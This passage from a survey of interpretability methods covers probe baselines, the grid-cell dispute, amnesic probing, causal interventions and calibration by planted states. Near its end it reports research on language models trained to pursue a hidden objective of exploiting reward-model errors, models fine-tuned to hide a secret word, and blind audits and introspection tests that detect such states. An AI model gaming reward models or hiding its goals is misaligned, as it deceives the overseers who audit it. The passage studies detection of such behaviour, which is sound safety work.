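The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Pythia's embeddings acquire their geographical information during training, so even if the trained layers had only matched the random ones, the model would still have learned geography in its embeddings. A random rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, but not as a baseline for a linear probe, which can learn rotated weights.

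### What a match with a random network leaves open

If a probe scores as well on a model with random layers as on the trained model, the score alone does not support the claim that training built the structure, though the information may still be present. The dead-salmon paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the embeddings and can still read after they pass through random layers.

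Similar scores also do not show that the two networks contain the same thing. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for different kinds of item, and they needed a measure of how widely the items' activity spread to tell them apart. The sentiment result does not establish that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because a test with 1,000 averaged reviews may be too weak to detect a real difference.

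The untrained network must also be a fair comparison. Heap and colleagues found that networks re-randomised to keep the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained Pythia did. They suspect that training changes the scale of the weights, and that the scale affects the measurements. An instrument that gives better results on the trained model than on the original untrained network may therefore have detected only a change of scale.

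Random networks should do worst on properties that are hard to read from the input, and the evidence mostly fits this. Disc ownership in Othello is such a property, which is why the random network did so badly there. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, where sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because its meaningful features tend to be rare, as words are, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. They also cite a study of one-layer language models in which automatic descriptions did separate trained from random networks.

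The objection is strongest when a method searches a whole network for anything it can describe, or when a property can almost be predicted from single words. Switching methods doesn't remove the need to compare against random networks, since even methods based on interventions can produce explanations for them.

### Grid cells and the designer's target

An untrained copy can't expose structure that training produced because a designer asked for it. The dispute over grid cells is the clearest example.

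Grid cells are nerve cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share a lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell, and the lattice spacing differs between modules. Biologists have good evidence that grid cells support path integration, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements.

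In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei trained networks to track position from velocity and reported grid-like units. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues gave a mathematical account of such results in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). The usual interpretation is that the networks converged on the brain's solution because the task required it, without anyone specifying the grid pattern. If that were right, grid cells would be an unusually good example of a state that a model built for itself.

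In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained to track position develop anything like grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the optimiser, the activation function and the form of the target. Nearly 90% learned the task, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the search concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before and a network counted as a success if a single unit scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry.

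The training target mattered most. A network can be trained to output its position as two coordinates, or through many units that each respond most strongly near one spot. Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids when the targets were coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps. Grids appeared when each unit's target was a narrow bump minus a wider one, with each bump scaled so that its values across all the units add up to 1.

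The reason lies in the spatial frequencies that such a target contains. Write σ₁ for the width of the narrow bump, σ₂ for the width of the wider one, and k for frequency. The strength of the target at each frequency is then roughly proportional to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero at k = 0, where the two terms cancel, and close to zero at high frequencies, where both vanish, so it peaks in between. If the wider bump is twice the width of the narrow one, the peak is at a wavelength of about 6.5σ₁, so σ₁ = 12 cm favours waves about 78 cm long. On a two-dimensional floor these waves can run in any direction, and three of them at angles of 60 degrees add up to a hexagonal lattice. A plain Gaussian bump has no such peak, because its strength only falls as frequency rises.

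The designer's choice of bump width therefore sets the lattice spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing in trained networks grew with the bump width. Almost all the networks had just one module, whereas animals have several.

They also found that the code differed from the published descriptions. The papers described two bumps of equal height, but the code scaled them to equal totals. With equal heights, the wider bump has a larger total than the narrow one and the peak no longer dominates. Networks trained on that target did not form grids.

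### What the two sides still disagree about

In a reply titled *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argued that all this agrees with their theory, because hexagonal grids appear when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. This fairly answers the charge that the result is merely fragile. The highlights of a later version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, still include the claim that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells, but they omit the special target.

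Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, responded that their complaint was that the theory describes the training target, and was never about fine-tuning. They point out that a shallow network with no velocity input, which can't path-integrate, also develops grids when trained on the same target.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the theory's accuracy. Under the theory, nonnegative activations favour hexagonal lattices over square ones, but their networks formed both. Their earlier sweep of unscaled bumps covered the range where the theory predicts grids. Only one of its 1,086 runs did better than the special target, and two runs that differed from it only in random seed did poorly. Sorscher and colleagues had released code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues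 found that these lattices depended on dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. Reducing or removing the dropout made the lattices disappear without harming path integration.

Both sides have used smoothed random noise as a null model. Smoothing leaves blobs with a typical spacing, and some of the resulting patterns score well for hexagonal symmetry by chance. Sorscher and colleagues used this null model to argue that an earlier network's grids were no better than noise. Schaeffer and colleagues later used it to show that networks with Gaussian targets did worse than noise at most levels of smoothing.

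A good match to brain recordings didn't settle the question either. In 2021 Nayebi, who later co-wrote the reply with Sorscher, and other researchers had fitted a linear regression from trained networks' activations to recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex, and it predicted the recordings well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the prediction score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions a network's activations effectively used. Activations that use more dimensions give the regression more ways to fit the recordings, whether or not the network resembles the brain.

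Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the literature in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and partly agree with each side. They don't think fine-tuning is a decisive objection, since the brain could have the right parameters. They are more worried about the special target, which is meant to represent place cells (cells that fire at particular spots), because plain Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better.

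But they also find that path integration contributes to the structure. Without it, the special target produces lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in animals. Adding path integration aligns them. When all the cells in a module share the same lattice, each with its own shift, a step north always leads from a given cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is, so the position estimate is easy to update. Shared lattices would be a poor choice if the only aim were to encode position efficiently, because any two places that produce the same response in one cell also produce the same response across the whole module.

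Dorrell and coauthors argue that grid cells emerge when a network combines path integration, an accurate code for position and biological limits such as nonnegative firing. To form several modules, the network also needs a training objective that stops rewarding it for separating places it can already tell apart. They know of only two such models, one of them Dorrell's, that produce several modules without having them built in. Training can therefore produce grid cells without the special target, but designers still have to choose the objective carefully, and none of these models reproduces all the main features of the biological system.

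The role of the grid units remains a problem. In animals, cells that respond to both a lattice position and a direction of movement appear to update the grid. Dorrell and Whittington report that in standard recurrent networks trained on the task, units with striped firing patterns do the updating, and the network can still track its position without the grid units.

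## The view that a state counts only if the system uses it

Training can produce structure that a network doesn't need, and the grid units seem to be an example. A probe on such units could be more accurate than one on an untrained copy of the network, and researchers could still learn nothing from it about how the network finds its position.

Many philosophers and interpretability researchers would say that a state the system doesn't use is not the system's own representation of anything. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the general problem with probing is that it relies on information (activity that correlates with the input or the world) rather than on use (activity that plays a role later in the system).

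The emphasis on use comes from the philosophy of mind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces it to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who argued in the 1980s that what a state represents depends on its function. That function depends on the system's history and on the later parts of the system that use the state.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into tests for language models. Divide a network at one layer, so that the earlier part computes an activation from the input and the later part computes the output from that activation. The activations represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, if they meet three conditions:

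- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property on new inputs is enough to show this.
- **Use.** The network uses that information for its task. To test this, a researcher edits an activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. The network's output should then get worse.
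- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can be wrong about the property. To test this, a researcher takes an input that the network handles badly and edits the activation towards the correct value. The output should then improve.

The output also has to change in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If an edit removes the information about grammatical number, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was", the edit has disturbed something else, and the change is not evidence that the model uses grammatical number.

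Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an example in which BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT is representing "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions for information and use but rejects the third. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task, so accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because that makes conclusions less general. But Harding does not offer the conditions as a complete definition, and the third is useful in practice even if representation doesn't require it. An edit that corrects a specific mistake is much harder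 to explain as accidental damage than an edit that makes the network worse, which almost any large edit can do.

### Deleting a property

Amnesic probing was an early test of whether a model uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted a property from BERT's final activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. To delete the property, they fitted a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on, and fitted a new probe to what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did almost no better than always guessing the most common label.

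Deleting directions does some damage whatever they contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT's word accuracy was as high as 94% because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
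| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The last two rows show the main result. A probe could read where phrases began and ended much better than guessing, which would score about 59%, yet deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. In that case, a probe could still read the boundaries from the final activations, even though the output doesn't depend on them there.

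They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion. This is weak evidence because, with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are clearer evidence that good probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

The first row, for grammatical relations, is harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and the random deletion did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels after the deletion and retrained its output stage. This restored word accuracy for the other properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion must have removed other information too.

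The results also changed when BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training. Its accuracy before any deletion was about 57%. Deleting information about grammatical relations now did no more damage than deleting random directions. Deleting information about the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random deletions, and deleting information about the ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries even in its final layer when the word is hidden. A finding that a network doesn't use a state applies only to the layer and task tested.

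### Why deleting one direction is not enough

As a shortcut, researchers often delete only the single direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place.

Suppose a layer stores the same bit y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a newly fitted one can read y perfectly from the second copy. The network's answers go wrong if the rest of the network reads the first copy, and don't change if it reads the second. Either way, the researcher hasn't found out whether the network needs y, because the layer still stores it.

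Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks of several designs, including transformers and Mamba, a design that carries a running state from one position to the next. One task was running parity, which required an answer at every position. In a Mamba network trained on this task, the original probe was 98.7% accurate. Jiang then deleted that probe's direction and fitted a new probe, which was 98.8% accurate. Across three tasks and five designs, new probes came within two percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

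Deleting one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy on parity by less than 5%. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, up to a limit of 100 of the layer's 128. In the table, a loss of 100% would mean that the network did no better than chance.

| Network trained on parity | Directions deleted (average) | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Accuracy lost | Lost with random deletion |
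|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9% | 2.4% |

These networks had to give parity as their answer, and Jiang mostly deleted it from the last layer, just before the output. The network almost certainly uses parity there, so the shortcut's near-zero results are a clear failure of the method to detect that use.

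The corrected test also has problems. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still read parity from the LSTM with 86% accuracy, although the LSTM had lost almost all its ability to answer. By Jiang's argument, this large drop in performance doesn't establish that the LSTM needed the parity information, since much of it was still available. The result for Mamba-2 is clearer, because the new probe's accuracy was close to chance.

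In one Mamba network, by contrast, a linear probe was at chance after 23 deletions, but the network answered as well as before. Since the deletions were in the last layer, the parity information must have survived there in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Jiang accepts that the method removes only what linear probes can find.

The larger networks, with 130 and 160 million parameters, also lost most of their accuracy on parity after repeated deletion. But deleting up to 256 directions, the limit for these networks, rarely reduced the probes' accuracy to chance.

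### Copying a state from one run into another

Replacing a state with a different one tests use more precisely than deleting it does. In an interchange intervention, a researcher copies part of an activation from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

For example, the next state of the two-unit parity network from the first section depends only on the new bit and the value of p − 2q, which is 1 for odd parity and 0 for even. The proposed algorithm stores one variable, the running parity, and flips it whenever a 1 arrives.

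1. Run the network on 1, 0, 1, 1. After two bits, p and q are 1 and 0, which means odd.
2. Run it on 1, 1. After two bits, p and q are 2 and 1, which means even.
3. Return to the first run, stop after two bits, and replace its p and q with 2 and 1.
4. Let the run continue with its own last two bits, 1 and 1.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Starting from "even", two more 1s should give odd, then even.

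The network does give odd, then even. Without the swap, it would have given even, then odd.

Copying the whole state is an easy test to pass, though. A recurrent network has no other record of the earlier bits, so its later answers have to follow whatever state the researcher copies in. To find out which part of the state carries parity, the researcher must copy only that part. Here one can rewrite p and q as two new numbers:

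u = p − 2q  
v = 2p + q

If u holds the parity, copying u alone should change the answers and copying v alone should not.

| Copied from the second run | p, q after the copy | Answers after the third and fourth bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0 | even, odd |
| Both units | 2, 1 | odd, even |
| u only | 0.8, 0.4 | odd, even |
| v only | 2.2, 0.6 | even, odd |
| p only | 2, 0 | neither (p − 2q is −1), even |

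The results for u and v are what the algorithm predicts. Copying the single unit p breaks the network, because neither unit stores parity alone. These tests show that the network uses a state, but not where the state came from, since they succeed here even though a person wrote the network's weights.

Causal abstraction generalizes this idea. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if some map matches parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, and changing a part has the same effect as changing its variable. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For parity, swaps that had no effect would still score about 50% on random strings, because half the pairs of strings would have the same parity anyway.

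In a large network, nobody knows in advance which combination of units to copy. A method called distributed alignment search learns the map from activations to new coordinates like u and v. It adjusts the map, which is usually required to be linear, until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. As with powerful probes, the learned map may supply the structure that researchers then attribute to the network.

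### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had already argued about how much freedom such a map should have. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. He was attacking the view that having a mind means running the right computation. If a rock runs every computation, then running the right one doesn't distinguish things that have minds from things that don't.

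On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the parity automaton goes through the states odd, odd, even, odd. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all different. If we define "odd" as being in r₁, r₂ or r₄, and "even" as being in r₃, the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's standard for implementation was too low. According to the summary in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, the system's transitions must be reliable and must also hold under conditions that did not occur. Its causal structure must match all the automaton's transitions, but Putnam's rock matches only a single run. If the third bit had been 0, the automaton would have stayed in "odd", but nothing about the rock would have changed.

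Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that any open system can match the trace of an automaton on one particular input over a limited time. He uses this to argue that computation can't explain conscious experience. The claim does little to help researchers who want to know what a network computes, because they also want to know what it would do with other inputs.

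Another reply concerns when someone chooses the map. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Petroncini compares the rock with a computer chip, where a fixed voltage threshold separates 0 from 1 before any program runs. For the rock, one has to know the computation before assigning its states to the rock. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* similarly notes that a list of consecutive integers could "implement" any computation this way, with one integer for each step.

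Interchange interventions seem to meet Chalmers's demand, because researchers change the state and check what happens next. But the interventions meet it only if the map can't be adjusted to give the desired result.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Given five assumptions, there is always a map under which the network implements the algorithm perfectly:

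- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers before training. The third can fail in theory, though Sutter and colleagues think it mostly holds in practice. Their theorem is about swaps between activations that the network produces from real inputs, as in the parity example.

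To see roughly why it works, suppose a network has memorised the parity of every short string. Each string has its own activation, so a complicated map can identify the string and rewrite its activation as a label ("odd" or "even") and an identifying number. A swap then combines the label from one string with the number from another. Most of these combinations don't correspond to any real string, so the map can be chosen to turn each one into an activation that produces the required answer. The lookup table then looks like a network that stores and updates parity.

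This objection is stronger than Putnam's because the network gives the right answers even after the changes researchers use to test it. But the theorem does not support Putnam's claim about rocks, since it applies only to networks that already solve the task.

The experiments also included networks that could not solve their tasks. In the first experiment, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. A proposed algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the results. With linear maps, interchange accuracy was lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the two results were easier to manipulate in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

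One rival algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50% even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. So a suitable map exists in theory, but training may not find it.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores only whether the giver was the first or second person introduced.

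Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, including two sizes that never learned it. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

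A model that can't do the task can't be using an internal variable to do it. The right answers after a swap must therefore come largely from the map, which the researchers had trained on the answers. An interchange score higher than the network's accuracy without intervention is a warning sign. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw such scores even with linear maps, and they accept that those maps may also have learned part of the task.

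Sutter and colleagues don't recommend abandoning causal tests. They advise deciding case by case which maps to allow. Researchers with good reason to think a feature is linear may restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise, they have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed principle for doing so. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear results are closer to the truth but say they can't justify that formally.

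### When the edit creates the state

A restricted map can still produce activations that the network never reaches by itself. When the two-unit network runs normally, its only states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Copying u alone gave (0.8, 0.4) and copying v alone gave (2.2, 0.6), although both maps were linear and the results looked correct.

Such states matter if another part of the network reacts to them. In the first section's example, an added unit fires when p is above 2 and triggers the sentence "my state has been altered". Copying v would activate this unit, because p becomes 2.2. A researcher might then conclude that v normally controls that sentence, even though the test itself caused the effect by activating a unit that never fires in ordinary runs.

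Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues, who described this problem in real networks in 2024. Editing a group of directions can change the output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect travels through a normally dormant parallel pathway. Harding adds that the risk grows when many layers follow the edit. Later layers may behave strangely on an unfamiliar activation, or a backup mechanism may cancel the edit and make a useful state look unused.

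Edits based on nonlinear probes are especially likely to fail in a different way, by changing the probe's reading but not the network's answer. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a transformer on two arithmetic tasks, each of which needed only two of the three numbers in the input. A nonlinear probe, but not a linear one, could read the remainder after division of the number that the task didn't need.

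When they used the nonlinear probes to edit activations, they found no evidence that the model used any of the variables, including the ones it needed. They concluded that the edits acted like adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a classifier (here, the probe) give the wrong answer.

They instead searched for the weights that compute a variable and switched those off. Removing the weights for a variable that both tasks needed ruined performance on both, while removing those for a variable that only one task needed ruined that task but left some performance on the other. Amnesic probing did not reveal this pattern. Switching off weights can also produce unfamiliar activations, but general damage does not easily explain why the network failed selectively.

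### Making interventions harder to pass

Defenders of causal tests have several ways to limit what the researcher supplies. The simplest is to restrict the map before looking at the results. A linear map is much less able to fit an arbitrary answer to every combination of inputs, and the researcher can also limit how many coordinates each swap copies. However, a test that uses a linear map may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly.

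Testing on new inputs also helps if they differ from the training inputs in the right way. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences that reused names from the training set, but interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only new names. This suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for who gives something to whom. Researchers can also run the same search for a map on random networks, as they do with probes.

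Researchers can keep activations close to natural ones by copying a whole activation from another real input. Jiang did this with a pretrained 24-layer Mamba that they had fine-tuned on parity. Copying one activation near the end of the network from a clean run into a corrupted one recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two outputs. Deleting any single direction there had not hurt performance. But a whole activation carries many properties, so this result doesn't show which one mattered.

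Harding points out that inputs differing in only one property are rare outside simple examples. Copying also assumes that the network represents the second input correctly. If BERT has mistaken a noun for a verb in that input, the researcher will copy the mistake.

For partial edits, Harding recommends making the smallest change that moves the probes for the property and comparing its effects with those of random changes of the same size. The researcher can also calculate the edit so that it preserves the predictions of probes for other properties, but this protects only the properties the researcher thought to include. If two properties always occur together in the training data, it may be impossible to change one without the other. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the network represents.

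## The case for planting states in order to test the instrument

Restricting the map and keeping edits small make a causal test harder to pass by accident, but neither shows that the test would detect a state that exists. To check that, researchers need a network whose state they already know, and the most direct way to get one is to plant the state themselves. Korznikov and colleagues could tell that sparse autoencoders were missing most of the features in artificial data only because they had generated those features.

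### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported signals from heavy bars of metal that should ring when a wave passes, and other groups with similar bars found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists had to know whose detector was good. A good detector finds waves if detectable waves are reaching the Earth, but physicists could learn whether they were only by building a good detector and looking.

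Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises the dispute that followed. Collins held that calibration alone can't validate a result, and that scientists escape the circle only through agreement from outside the experiment. Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of experiments, replied that calibration lets physicists validate results without first settling how to interpret them.

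An experimenter calibrates an instrument by feeding it a known substitute for the signal. For the metal bars, this was a short electrostatic pulse that shook the bar slightly. If a detector misses pulses of a certain strength, its failure to detect waves of that strength is weak evidence that there were none. Collins's side replied that one can always dispute whether an electrostatic pulse affects a bar the way a gravitational wave would.

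The same circularity arises with probes. Researchers trust a probe for plans because it finds plans, and they believe the plans exist because the probe found them. Planting a state breaks the circle because researchers then know in advance what the probe should find. How much this test establishes depends on whether planted states are enough like the states that networks build for themselves, and Collins would have disputed that they are.

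### Hidden objectives and blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a goal in a language model. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues first taught their language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited other errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had acquired the general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just specific habits.

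Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data.

The teams worked blind, so they couldn't adjust their analysis to fit the answer, and the organisers could check each conclusion against what they had planted. But the teams combined several tools, so their success doesn't give a detection rate for any one instrument. Marks and colleagues studied eight techniques separately in a follow-up, though by then the investigators knew the objective.

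AI agents can also carry out audits like this on their own. Agents that Bricken and colleagues built in 2025 uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had inserted into a language model.

### Narrow training leaves unusual traces

A planted objective may be much easier to find than one that arose on its own. The evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which studied 33 language models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) for a single narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, others to give bad medical or financial advice, and others to hide a secret word. One had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

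The method compares each model with its own earlier version on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

δ = h(after fine-tuning) − h(before fine-tuning)

Here h is the activation at a middle layer. The researchers averaged δ over 10,000 passages of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens. They converted the average into the words it most resembled, and they also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For the model fine-tuned to like cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the average and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model mentioned a cat coffee.

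Researchers gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to data in which every example shared a theme. The result is a constant push towards that theme, even on the first words of an unrelated web page. A goal that a model formed during ordinary training would presumably be active only when it was relevant. So an instrument could pass a test on narrowly trained models by reading the constant push, but fail to read a goal formed in ordinary training.

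Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this push, although some models then learned the intended fact or behaviour less well. This suggests a stricter test, in which an instrument has to find the planted objective after researchers have diluted its traces. The 33 models did not include the one Marks and colleagues built, so it is unclear how much their audit depended on such traces.

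### Injecting a concept and asking the model about it

Concept injection plants a state in a model while it runs, without changing its training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses this method to test the model's own report as the instrument. The researcher knows what was injected and when, and so can check whether the report is right.

The first step is to find an activation pattern for a concept such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation just before it began to reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same request with other words in place of "bread":

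v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. To inject the concept, he multiplied this vector by the injection strength and added it to the activations at one layer, much as Nanda and colleagues did to edit the Othello board. He repeated this for 50 randomly chosen words. For some demonstrations he used pairs of prompts instead, such as one in capital letters and one in ordinary type.

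According to the prompt, a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and some trials contain an injection while others are controls. The model is then asked "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues through the answer.

A second language model scored the answers. It counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before using the word. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one.

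The 20% applies to the best combination of layer and strength that Lindsey found, a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and a strength of 2. Weak injections usually went unnoticed. Strong ones dominated the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors. They had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

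Lindsey proposes four criteria for calling a report introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the experiment tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | The researcher knows which concept, if any, was injected |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | Injected trials are compared with controls |
| Internality | The model did not infer its state from its own earlier words | The claim of detection must come before the concept word |
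| Metacognitive representation | The report comes from a representation of the state and does not simply put the state into words | The question is whether there is an injected thought, which takes a further step beyond saying "bread" |

Lindsey says that there is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, which the first section called second-order representation. If an injection of "love" makes a model say "I am thinking about love", the injection may just have pushed the word "love" into the sentence. The concept of love doesn't push a model to claim that a thought has been injected, so a correct "yes" is harder to explain this way. The models also described how the injected thoughts felt, and Lindsey warns that they may have made up these details.

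An injection might also make the model hallucinate extra text in its input. Lindsey tested this by injecting an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence. The models could still copy out the sentence and also name the injected concept when asked about their thoughts. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's own reply. When asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text.

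### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often.

Control questions with obvious answers can't rule out a push toward "yes" that would matter for a question the model finds uncertain. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by ten. A 0.1% chance of "yes" then rises to about 1%, which is easy to miss, but a 20% chance rises to about 71%.

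*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on a wider range of questions. Answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. The largest shift on the question about injection was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the answers to the questions people often get wrong shifted more than the answer about injection.

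Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, made the controls resemble the original prompt more closely. They tested two of the largest open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, with 821 concepts. For injections at many of the layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its answers at those layers are no evidence of introspection. At the layers where its answers to the two questions differed, the model still claimed in up to 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the question about itself, so part of the effect remained under these controls.

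In trials where the models answered "no", reading the middle layers as if they were the output showed that the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The last layers then brought the odds down again. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", an injection lowered the odds of "yes". A general push towards "yes" would have raised them in both cases.

### Detection without identification

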